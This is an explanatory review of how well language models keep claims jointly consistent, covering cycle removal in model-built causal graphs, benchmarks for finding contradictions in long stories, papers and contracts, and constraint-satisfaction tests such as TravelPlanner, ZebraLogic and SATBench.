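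Their alternative prompts the model with three variables at a time and instructs it to avoid cycles among them. Each pair appears in many triplets, and a majority vote decides its direction. The table shows the number of cycles in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers for two medical graphs, Child (20 variables, about heart disease in babies) and Neuropathic (22 variables, about nerve pain). The counts are minimums because they leave out longer cycles.

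| Method | Child | Neuropathic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, basic question | over 3,000 | over 5,000 |
| Pairs, with worked examples and reasoning | over 500 | 5 |
| Triplets | 391 | 772 |
| Triplets, then cycle removal | 0 | 0 |

Asking about triplets worked much better than the basic question, but on Neuropathic it produced far more cycles than pairwise questions with worked examples. GPT-4, the stronger model, still produced over 10,000 cycles on each graph with the basic question. Human volunteers also created cycles in two of four small graphs when they answered pairwise questions, but none when they answered questions about triplets.

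The triplet method still produces cycles for two reasons. A ring of four links, like the café's, can pass every check of three variables. The majority vote can also combine answers from different triplets into a cycle that none of them contained, just as voting created a contradiction in the court example. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) reports the same effect with newer methods, where combining several generated graphs made cycles more frequent.

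Asking a model for the whole causal graph at once doesn't necessarily help. When Koupaee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on events in news articles, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs) was 70.9% when it produced the whole graph at once and 73.9% when it judged each pair separately. Balanced accuracy rose to 79.3% when several copies of the model, each told to focus on a different kind of evidence, discussed the links. These figures don't show how many cycles the graphs contained.

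### Finding the orders that fit best

Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad (2026), in *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, look for the causal orders that agree best with a model's answers, instead of a full graph. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask whether A causes B in several different wordings, and record the share of "yes" answers. Do the same for B and A.
2. Draw an arrow in the direction with the larger share, or a plain line if the shares are equal.
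3. Find every order that removes all cycles by reversing arrows at the lowest total cost, where reversing an arrow costs the difference between the two shares.

If 60% of the answers have the café's income affecting staffing and 30% have staffing affecting income, reversing the arrow from income to staffing carries a penalty of 0.3. If the penalty for each of the other three arrows is larger, the method reverses this one and puts staffing first. When two solutions have the same penalty, the method returns both, so a tester can see which arrow directions the answers don't settle.

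Baldo and colleagues use "consistency" to mean agreement between repeated answers, measured as the share that are "yes". They guarantee a correct order only if the model favours the right direction for every cause and effect. If every pair of variables is causally related, such answers can't form a cycle, so the guarantee covers only cases that need no repair.

With GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, the method did fairly well against the triplet method and six methods that infer causes from data. It had the lowest ordering error on 7 of 12 published graphs when the data came from linear models, and on 8 of the 12 when the data was non-linear. On four graphs, every order it returned was correct.

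### Does removing a cycle remove the false link?

Several recent systems let a model propose causal links freely, then remove the cycles. *Augur* (2025) prompts a model to name the "weakest link" in each cycle and justify removing it. *CauTion* (2026) lets the model reverse or delete links that an algorithm marks as uncertain.

If the true graph has no cycles, at least one link in any cycle is false, but the cycle doesn't show which. Deleting the link with the lowest confidence can therefore remove a true claim and keep a false one, as with the answers about Ana's trip. If the cycle describes real feedback with the times left out, as in the café example, deleting any link removes a true claim.

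The best available evidence comes from *MaSCoD* (Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal, 2026). When a model proposes a link in both directions, the system first has it choose one. The system then tries different ways of breaking the remaining cycles and keeps the graph that best balances fitting the data with having few links. For a dataset on protein signalling in cells, GPT-5.4's graphs contained 70.2% of the 19 reference links before these two steps and 52.6% afterwards. The steps therefore removed about three correct links on average, though the figures don't separate their effects. Besides 10 reference links, the final graphs still had about 19 links that were not in the reference graph.

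When causal claims form a cycle, data can't always identify the false link, because in simple linear models "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit equally well. It is safer to report the whole cycle, check whether adding dates would make it a feedback loop, and reread the sentences each link came from.

Researchers could test cycle removal directly by adding one false link that completes a cycle in a known graph, then counting how often each method deletes that link. In a cycle of four links, deleting one at random would remove the false link a quarter of the time.

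## Finding contradictions in long stories and documents

A contradiction in a long story can involve dates, places, causes, names, promises or rules of magic, and the conflicting statements may be thousands of words apart. Some researchers plant a contradiction in a finished text and ask a model to find it, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Others search long texts written by a model, which covers natural errors but doesn't show how many the search missed.

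### Planting a contradiction in a finished story

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) plant continuity errors in stories. A continuity error is a statement whose opposite follows from the rest of the story and readers' ordinary beliefs. In the film *Citizen Kane*, for example, reporters investigate a man's last word although he died alone. These facts conflict only if we assume that nobody hears the last words of someone who dies alone.

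By this definition, each of the three claims about Ana's trip is an error, because any two of them rule out the third. Ahuja and colleagues avoid having to choose by starting with an existing story and altering it, so the altered lines are the error:

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts and lists facts about the characters and setting from the first act.
2. It rates how much each fact matters later. The program keeps facts of middling importance, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one produces nonsense.
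3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. GPT-4o judges whether the changed lines contradict the rest. The story stays in only if at least four of five samples say yes.
6. At least three people check the error, and the majority decides.

In one story, a farmer called Eckert lives alone and never speaks about himself. In the altered version, he disappears and his neighbours trade theories based on personal stories he had told them over the years.

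People accepted about 70% of the altered stories they checked. The resulting benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 altered stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A second set has 97 altered fairy tales and 103 originals, averaging 2,703 words. The lead author alone checked about two thirds of this longer set.

Models have two tasks, and the easier is to say whether the story contains an error. In the harder one, localisation, they must also select the sentences containing the error and the sentences it contradicts, and they get credit if each selection includes at least one correct sentence. "No error" is the right answer for an original story in both tasks, so a model that always gives that answer scores about 50%.

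| Evaluator | Accuracy, short | Precision, short | Recall, short | Localisation, short | Accuracy, long | Localisation, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 73% | 83% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, double-checked | 74% | 81% | 63% | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 68% | 87% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 96% | 42% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
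| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 64% | 72% | 45% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 56% | 73% | 38% | 53% | 16% |
| Sentence-pair checker | 53% | 52% | 100% | 4% | 48% | 0% |
| Always "no error" | 50% | – | 0% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Human readers | 76% | 84% | 64% | 68% | – | – |

Precision here is the share of flagged stories that contain a planted error, and recall is the share of altered stories that the evaluator flagged.

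The human readers, nine undergraduates majoring in English, judged 50 of the short stories. They raised fewer false alarms than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but missed more errors, usually because they overlooked a detail. The sentence-pair checker is a small network that looks for contradictions between any two sentences. It flagged every altered story but also more than 90% of the originals, because sentences that fit together in context can seem incompatible in isolation.

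More reasoning didn't reliably help. When o3-mini's reasoning effort went from low to high, its accuracy on the short stories rose from 55% to 63%, but its localisation score fell from 52% to 47%.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to models of late 2026. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which trains models on FlawedFictions, still cites o3-mini's 63% as an example of what large commercial models achieve.

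Original stories can contain errors too. When four models reported errors in the originals, human annotators agreed with 17 of the 145 reports they checked. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they agreed with 8 of 37. Ahuja and colleagues left these stories out of the final scores. Any test that uses published texts as clean examples needs a similar check, or it will penalize models for finding real mistakes.

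### Errors in summaries and retellings

Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its answers double-checked, to look for contradictions in texts that models had written. Several models had summarized 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retold the 207 original short stories in modern settings.

- **Summaries.** The detector flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries. In one tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A summary left out the waking, so the dragon seems to chase the prince in his sleep.
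- **Modern retellings.** The detector flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings and 53% of GPT-4o-mini's. Some retellings kept a talking horse but gave no sign that anyone in the modern world found it strange.

The figures for the originals are close to the detector's false-alarm rates. Its accuracy and recall on FlawedFictions imply that it wrongly flags about 15% of clean short stories and 30% of clean long ones. Since the summaries are shorter than the originals, the increase from 31% to 45% may understate how many errors summarizing adds.

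We can also estimate how many retellings contain an error. If the detector flags 63% of flawed stories and 14% of clean ones, then

share with an error = (share flagged − 0.14) ÷ (0.63 − 0.14).

This gives about 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel out, and about 80% for GPT-4o-mini. The estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to detect as planted ones and that modern retellings don't cause extra false alarms. The second assumption is doubtful because a reader might accept the talking horses.

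### Searching stories that models write

ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced, tests much longer texts. It has 2,000 prompts, each requesting a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a basic plot, while others provide an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. A program called ConStory-Checker then searches each story for 19 types of error in five categories:

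| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates, conflicting durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Inconsistent memories, impossible knowledge, changing skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building | Broken rules of the world, broken social norms, conflicting geography |
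| Facts and details | Changing appearance, changing names, conflicting numbers |
| Narrative style | Shifts in point of view, tone or style |

Some of these types are not contradictions between claims. An abandoned subplot leaves a question open, and a joke at a funeral may spoil the mood, but all the claims in the story can still be true together. A score for joint consistency should exclude such types.

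The checker uses OpenAI's o4-mini and works in four stages:

1. It reads the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that may conflict.
2. It compares these passages two at a time and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the type of error and the reasoning.
4. It puts the results into a standard report.

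Because stage 2 works with pairs, the checker can miss a three-claim conflict like Ana's.

#### Results by model

Li and colleagues' main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged across stories. They also calculate a rank score. For each prompt, they rank the models by the number of words divided by one more than the number of errors, then average each model's ranks. Lower is better on both measures. The table shows eight of the models and writing systems they tested.

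| Model or system | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story | Average words | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 | 3.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 | 4.90 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.18 | 4,949 | 8.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 0.27 | 6,237 | 6.39 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 0.53 | 13,393 | 5.45 |
| Grok-4 | 0.670 | 0.19 | 2,765 | 13.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 | 17.59 |
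| DOME | 1.033 | 0.84 | 8,399 | 6.94 |

The rank scores come from the paper's main table. The paper's text gives 2.80 instead of 3.05 for GPT-5 and 4.54 instead of 4.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Dividing errors by length corrects for the difference but doesn't penalize a model for ignoring the requested length. *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, recommends considering error density and story length together. The rank score rewards length too much. It gives 2,250 points to a 9,000-word story with three errors, but only 1,241 to an error-free story of 1,241 words. As a result, DOME ranks above GLM-4.6 even though it makes about twice as many errors per 10,000 words.

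#### Results by length, type and position

The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length. Most were in facts and details or in the timeline and plot. The error rate also varied with the kind of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words when given only a basic plot and 0.39 when continuing an existing opening.

For six of the seven types of contradiction with published positions, the story established the fact, on average, about 20–24% of the way through and contradicted it at 34–49%. (According to the paper's text, most contradictions fall between 40% and 60%.) The distance between the two passages was largest for geography, at 31% of the story (about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story), and only 5% for shifts in point of view.

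Li and colleagues also measured how uncertain two open Qwen models were about each next word. The larger model's average uncertainty was 12% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text, and the smaller model's was 19% higher. The researchers suggest using high uncertainty as a signal to recheck a passage while the model is still writing.

### How many errors the checker misses

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model produce 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists searched the same stories for errors. In this table, precision is the share of reported errors that matched a planted one, and recall is the share of planted errors found.

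| Category | Checker, precision | Checker, recall | Writers, average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 0.960 | 0.605 | 0.242 |
| Facts and details | 0.845 | 0.625 | 0.068 |
| Narrative style | 0.921 | 0.350 | 0.090 |
| Timeline and plot | 0.816 | 0.600 | 0.203 |
| World-building | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| **All** | **0.884** | **0.550** | **0.139** |

The writers found 171 errors (17.1%) according to the paper's text, but an average of 138.5 (13.9%) according to its table. Both figures are weak evidence of what careful readers can do, because the writers earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days, which is about five minutes per story if they worked eight hours a day.

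These results allow a rough correction for errors the checker missed. It reported 0.37 errors per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If 88.4% of those are real and they make up 55% of all the errors, the true number is

0.37 × 0.884 ÷ 0.550 ≈ 0.59 errors per story.

However, this assumes that precision is the same in ordinary stories, which is unlikely because the test stories each had five planted errors to find. The checker made 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. If it raised false alarms at the same rate in Claude's stories, nearly all of the 0.37 errors reported per story would be false, and the corrected number would be only (0.37 − 0.36) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.02.

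The false-alarm rate seems to be lower in ordinary stories, since the checker reported only 0.09 errors per GPT-5 story and so can't have raised more than 0.09 false alarms per story. If the same limit holds for Claude's stories, the corrected number is between 0.51 and 0.67. Some of the 72 unmatched reports may also be real errors that the Qwen model made by accident. Running the checker on stories that people have confirmed to be consistent would measure the false-alarm rate.

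The recall figure may also be wrong. If the checker finds natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the estimate of 0.59 doubles to 1.19. The test also doesn't show how often the checker misses conflicts among three or more passages, because the annotation form had room for only one fact and one contradicting quotation.

Two of the five examples the paper uses to show the checker's ability look like false alarms. In one, a narrator plays music beneath the ruins of an opera house and later describes a night when the house was full of life. The second passage could easily be a memory from before the building fell into ruin. In the other, a hitchhiker started travelling ten years before the millennium and later says he has been travelling for about six years. The checker interpreted the first statement as meaning that he had been travelling for ten years, but both statements are true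 if the scene takes place in 1996. A checker that recorded when each claim holds, as FactTrack does, could avoid such mistakes.

### Counting errors in longer texts

Errors per 10,000 words is a fair measure only if the checker finds the same share of errors in texts of every length. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) suggests that this isn't the case for novels. Wan and Chen used a language model to look for contradictions in complete stories written by an earlier version of their writing system. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of about 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. Errors per 10,000 words therefore fell by about half, probably because the model couldn't list every contradiction in such a long text.

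Their solution is to give the judge the whole story but have it report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages is in roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge then searches a similar amount of text however long the story is, and can still use all the earlier text as evidence.

Wan and Chen tested whether language models could find contradictions in long stories by inserting 120 obvious ones, with up to 101,000 words between the two conflicting statements. Their main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected all 120. In an earlier test, a weaker judge's recall fell from 93% at 10,000–20,000 words to 53% at 50,000–100,000 words. Recall in long texts therefore depends on the judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success with obvious contradictions doesn't show that it can find subtle ones.

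The judge also raised many false alarms in the same test. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of compatible statements, and the judge flagged six of these as the type of contradiction under test and 19 as some kind of error, mostly a shift in style. It classified each real contradiction under about four types on average, so one mistake can count several times.

Counting error types instead of individual reports doesn't solve this. According to Wan and Chen, ConStory-Bench's released code counts how many of the 19 types appear in a story. It would count three conflicting dates as one error, but would still count one mistake as four if it were filed under four types. If the published results came from this code, the 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a number of error types, and the correction above applies only loosely.

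Wan and Chen compared two ways of helping a model remember what it has written. One rewrites a summary after every chapter. The other, their NstAgent, keeps separate records of the characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and can look up earlier chapters. The table gives reported contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Writer | Story length | Rewritten summary | NstAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
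| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10,000 words | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100,000 words | 9.4 | 7.2 |

Separate records helped most in long stories. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 100,000 words, they cut reports of changing names from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words, and reports of inconsistent memories from 2.09 to 1.05. A summary that a model rewrites forty times can easily lose a name or an eye colour.

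These densities are far higher than those from Li and colleagues. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a whole story in one response, the judge reported 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words, about 70 times the density for the older GPT-5. The change of judge and instructions is a more likely explanation than the newer model writing so much less consistently. In one comparison, marking every chapter as part of the search nearly tripled the number of reported contradictions, and about the same share of them were correct.

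Results can differ widely even with the same judge. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) also uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge on ConStory-Bench, and reports 0.185 to 1.125 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with five memory systems. Error densities are therefore comparable only within a study that keeps the judge, instructions and counting rule fixed.

### Contradictions in nonfiction

ContraDoc, the 2024 dataset used to test FactTrack, covers several kinds of documents. Each contradictory document contains one sentence that conflicts with the rest, in one of eight ways. For example, one sentence might say that Zully donated her kidney and another that she never did.

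In the FactTrack study, GPT-4o-mini missed nearly all of the contradictory documents when asked directly. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) gives much better results for GPT-4o with voting over repeated answers. GPT-4o flagged 78.7% of the contradictory documents, but also 29.7% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one document in ten contained a contradiction, only about 23% of the flagged documents would be contradictory.

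#### Scientific papers

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI conference papers, one in each altered copy. They first changed random sentences, which produced both serious and trivial errors. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a graph of each paper's claims, evidence and methods, and measured how serious an error was by its distance from a main claim, with 0 for a contradiction in the main claim itself.

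Their reviewing system has Claude Sonnet 4 read a paper three times, first to outline it, then to take critical notes, and finally to write a review. Four reviews of each paper together caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the share caught by the next best system. Part of this advantage came from using Claude instead of the OpenAI models that the other systems used. All the systems generally found fewer errors at greater distances.

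The system did much worse on real errors. For papers that their authors had withdrawn, its reviews identified the stated error in 16% of cases and raised a similar concern in 26%. There are several possible reasons:

- Planted errors can be easier to notice. People who read 50 of them found that 34% disrupted the flow of the text and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.
- The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers.
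- Some withdrawal notices are too vague to match with a review.
- Many of the real errors are flawed proofs, which may not contradict anything else in the paper.

The gap is still a reason for caution about applying recall measured on planted errors to natural ones, as the correction for Claude's stories does. These scores also count only the errors found, so listing many imaginary weaknesses doesn't lower a review's score.

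*FLAWS* (2025) provides another 713 pairs of papers and inserted errors, and tests whether models can locate them.

#### Contracts and policies

A contract may be consistent by itself but conflict with another contract, a policy or a court filing. *LegalWiz* (2025) generates artificial legal documents with contradictions both within and between documents, because most earlier datasets covered only single documents. Artificial documents make it easy to control the type of contradiction, but they don't show how common contradictions are in real documents. Sami and colleagues did find five contradictions in real university and government policies.

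### Lies, false beliefs and unreliable narrators

Some contradictions in a story are deliberate. In a Norwegian folk tale in FlawedFictions, a traveller stays at Halvor's cottage with a white bear, which chases away a group of trolls. A year later, a troll asks Halvor whether he still has his big cat, meaning the bear. Halvor bluffs that the cat is lying under the stove and now has seven kittens even fiercer than she is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its answers double-checked, wrongly reported an error because the bear belonged to the traveller.

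An extractor can prevent this mistake by recording who makes each claim. "The bear is under Halvor's stove" contradicts the statement that the traveller took the bear away, but "Halvor tells the troll that the bear is under his stove" is consistent with it.

A checker also has to track what each character believes. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. Leo's belief that the key is still in the drawer is false, but the story is consistent. If Leo instead walks straight to the book, the story is inconsistent, because he had no way of learning that the key was there. A checker that records only the key's location would wrongly flag Leo's belief and miss the real error. The paper's memory system, NarraWorld, stores facts about the world separately from each character's beliefs and records how the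 character acquired those beliefs.

Unreliable narrators are harder to handle, because the narrator is usually the source of nearly every claim in the story. If an extractor put "the narrator says that" before each claim, no story would count as inconsistent, since a narrator can say incompatible things. A tester can instead treat the narrator as truthful until the text gives a reason for doubt, and report this as a background assumption. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker doesn't distinguish errors from surprise endings or information that the author deliberately withholds.

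One experiment suggests that models have trouble recognizing when a story explains an apparent contradiction. Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o add an explanation to each altered story to resolve the planted error, then used these stories instead of the originals as the error-free examples. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse on this version of the test. But nobody checked whether the explanations worked, so some of the models' apparent false alarms may have been correct. A better test would use pairs of stories with the same apparent contradiction, where people have confirmed that only one story explains it. A model would get credit only for judging both stories correctly.

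Readers can also understand a story that contains a real contradiction. For example, Dr Watson's war wound is in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his knee in another. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1978 that we can decide what is true in such a story by considering revised versions that repair the contradiction but stay close to the original. Watson is wounded in every such version, in either the arm or the knee, so a reader can be sure that he was wounded without knowing where.

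## Plans and puzzles with stated constraints

In a travel request or a logic puzzle, the constraints are stated in the question. A tester doesn't have to extract them from a story, and a program can check an answer against each one. This makes it much easier to measure whether a model can satisfy many constraints at once.

### A sensible plan that breaks the budget

Suppose Ana asks a model to plan a weekend by the sea for at most €200. She wants to visit each place during its opening hours, have enough time to get from one stop to the next, and never eat at the same restaurant twice. The model suggests this plan:

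| Time | Stop | Opening hours | Travel from last stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat 10:00–12:00 | Castle | 9:00–17:00 | – | €15 |
| Sat 12:30–13:30 | Lunch at Rosa's | 12:00–15:00 | 20 min | €20 |
| Sat 14:00–16:00 | Sea museum | 10:00–17:00 | 15 min | €15 |
| Sat 19:00–20:30 | Dinner at the Harbour Grill | 18:00–23:00 | 25 min | €30 |
| Sat 21:00 | Hotel | – | 10 min | €70 |
| Sun 10:00–12:00 | Gallery | 10:00–18:00 | 15 min | €10 |
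| Sun 12:30–13:30 | Lunch at the Corner Café | 8:00–22:00 | 10 min | €15 |
| Sun 14:00–15:30 | Botanic garden | 9:00–16:00 | 20 min | €10 |
| Sun 18:00–19:30 | Dinner at the Mill | 17:00–22:00 | 30 min | €35 |

The plan costs €220 in total, although every line looks sensible. Each place is open when Ana is there, she has enough time to travel between them, and no price stands out.

The obvious fixes break other rules. Dinner at the Corner Café on Sunday would cost €15 instead of €35 and bring the total to exactly €200, but Ana would then eat there twice. A nearby hostel charges only €50, but it requires a stay of at least two nights. One solution is to replace the castle and the botanic garden with walks on the beach, which saves €25.

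### Why a test needs two scores

A program would check 18 constraints in Ana's plan: opening hours at eight stops, eight trips between stops, the restaurant rule and the budget. The plan meets 17 of them, or 94%, but Ana can't use it as it stands. A test should therefore report both the share of constraints met and the share of plans that meet all their constraints. The first score depends on how the tester counts. If each type of constraint counted once, Ana's plan would meet only three of the four types, while the second score would still be zero.

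In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call these scores the micro and macro pass rates:

- micro pass rate = constraints met in all plans ÷ constraints in all plans
- macro pass rate = plans that meet every constraint ÷ all plans

If each plan has ten independent constraints and a model meets each one 90% of the time, about 35% of its plans will meet all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.349). For 90% of its plans to meet all ten, the model would have to meet each constraint about 99% of the time.

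If constraints don't fail independently, the same 90% is compatible with any pass rate from 0% (if each constraint fails in different plans) to 90% (if they all fail in the same plans), so a tester can't work out one score from the other.

The gap is large in practice. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 467 planning problems, such as staff schedules, deliveries and trips, each with a checklist of requirements.

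| Model | Checklist items met | Plans that meet every item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 92.4% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 84.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 90.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.4% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.1% | 0.3% |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 met fewer checklist items than at medium effort, but slightly more of its plans passed. Long checklists were harder. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.4 passed 63.4% of problems with two to six items and 40.0% of those with 15 or more. Wrong calculations or assignments caused at least 61% of the failures for every model that Zhao and colleagues analysed, while forgotten constraints rarely caused failures.

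Some of the gap may come from the scoring. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model weaker than the best models it judged, applied the checklists. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of checklist items and its errors are independent, it will fail 26% of perfect plans with 15 items. A program that applies fixed rules avoids this problem.

### Travel plans and schedules

TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days to one, two or three cities. Easy requests are for one traveller and set only a budget. Medium requests are for groups and add one requirement about the food or the room. Hard requests add three requirements, which can also concern transport. Students wrote a valid plan for every request, and Xie and colleagues based the budgets on the cost of these plans, so every request has a solution but leaves little money to spare. A script checks plans against the traveller's requirements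 and eight "commonsense" rules, such as not repeating a restaurant.

When GPT-4-Turbo received all the necessary information, it met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. If its errors were independent, about 18% of plans would have met all eight. Only 4.4% of its plans also met all the traveller's requirements. When the model had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself, this fell to 0.6%.

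The model did worst on constraints that depend on several parts of the plan. It chose a reasonable order of cities at least 99% of the time, but it kept to the budget in only 25–37% of plans, depending on difficulty, and met hotels' minimum stays in 29–37%. A simple program that always chose the cheapest option met more of the travellers' requirements than GPT-4-Turbo (52.4% compared with 44.3%), but none of its plans passed.

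*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) puts flight connections, travel times and calendars in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for them. The model has to plan 1,600 trips and 1,000 days of meeting friends, and schedule 1,000 work meetings. Adding cities, people or days makes the problems harder.

In one example, a traveller has 14 days for three cities and wants seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest. The only direct flights connect Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. A day with a flight counts for both cities, so the traveller can spend days 1–7 in Reykjavik, 7–10 in London and 10–14 in Bucharest. A checker that counted each day only once would add the stays up to 16 days and wrongly report a conflict.

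Zheng and colleagues designed each trip problem to have only one solution and compared the models' answers with it. The best scores on a first attempt were 34.8% for planning trips, 47.0% for meeting friends and 48.9% for scheduling work meetings. On trips with ten cities, every model scored below 5%. Asking a model to check and correct its own trip plan made the results worse.

### Logic grids and satisfiability puzzles

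In a logic grid puzzle, clues such as "the person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the person who likes milk" determine who lives in each house and what they like. For *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles:

1. A program fills a grid at random, with two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as names, drinks and hobbies.
2. It lists clues that are true of this grid.
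3. It removes clues one at a time, using a solver to make sure that the rest still allow only one solution.

With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M ways to fill the grid. Three houses with four attributes allow 1,296, while six houses with six attributes allow about 1.4 × 10^17. The researchers also measured difficulty by counting how often the Z3 solver reached a contradiction and had to backtrack.

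OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, solved 81.0% of the puzzles in the best of three runs. It solved 97.2% of the puzzles in the smallest size group and 42.5% in the largest. GPT-4o filled in 50.3% of the cells correctly but solved only 31.7% of the puzzles.

Voting over 32 samples raised GPT-4o's score to 38.0%, and voting over 128 did no better. But for 69.1% of the puzzles, at least one of the 128 samples was correct. A program could find that sample without an answer key, because only the correct grid satisfies every clue. When the constraints are known, checking each sample against them can therefore work much better than voting.

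Of these benchmarks, *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing joint consistency itself, because a model has to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold. A program generates logical formulas, and GPT-4o turns them into stories. In one, three musicians decide what to perform:

- Carol performs rock.
- Either Carol doesn't perform rock, or Bob performs jazz.
- Either Bob doesn't perform jazz, or Alice performs jazz.
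- Alice doesn't perform jazz.

The first two conditions imply that Bob performs jazz. The third then implies that Alice does too, which contradicts the fourth. All four conditions are needed to produce the contradiction, so they form a minimal conflict.

The benchmark has 2,100 puzzles, with 4 to 19 conditions in the easy ones and 31 to 50 in the hard ones. The best model, o4-mini, was right on 89.4% of all puzzles. On the hard puzzles, it recognized 91.1% of the consistent lists of conditions but 65.0% of the inconsistent ones. GPT-4o recognized 81.1% of the consistent lists and 18.9% of the inconsistent ones, so it called about four in five lists consistent whether they were or not.

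A model may correctly label a list "consistent" without having found a solution. In a separate check of the models' reasoning, o4-mini labelled 95.0% of the consistent lists correctly but gave a valid solution for only 73.2%. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the solutions, and it sometimes rejected valid ones, so the 73.2% may be somewhat too low.

#### Timelines as constraint puzzles

The generated timelines from Zhou and colleagues also work this way. Their framework, TRACE, treats each stated relation as a constraint on two intervals. It first links all the events in a random tree, which can't contain a contradiction, then adds further relations and rejects any that would create one. The difficulty of a timeline is

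n^1.75 × w,

where n is the number of events and w is the average weight of the stated relations. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8, "before" has 1.0, and "overlaps" and "during" have 2.0. Sixteen events with an average weight of 1.45 give a difficulty of about 186, roughly the highest level in the test.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average of the eight models, giving the right answer with only valid steps on 83.0% of all questions and 75.5% of the hardest ones. On another 22.0% of the hardest questions, its answer was right but at least one step was invalid. A test that scored only the answers would therefore give it 97.5% on those questions, leaving little room to measure improvement.

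Both figures are hard to interpret. The program rejects steps that are true but less precise than what the solver can derive, so some of the "invalid" steps may be harmless. For each pair of events, the program can generate questions about 13 relations, only one of which is correct. If the researchers sampled these questions evenly, a model that always answered "no" would be right 92% of the time.

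### Which tests are nearly solved

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes Natural Plan as saturated by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, although GPT-5-mini solved only 2% of the trip-planning problems in the same study.

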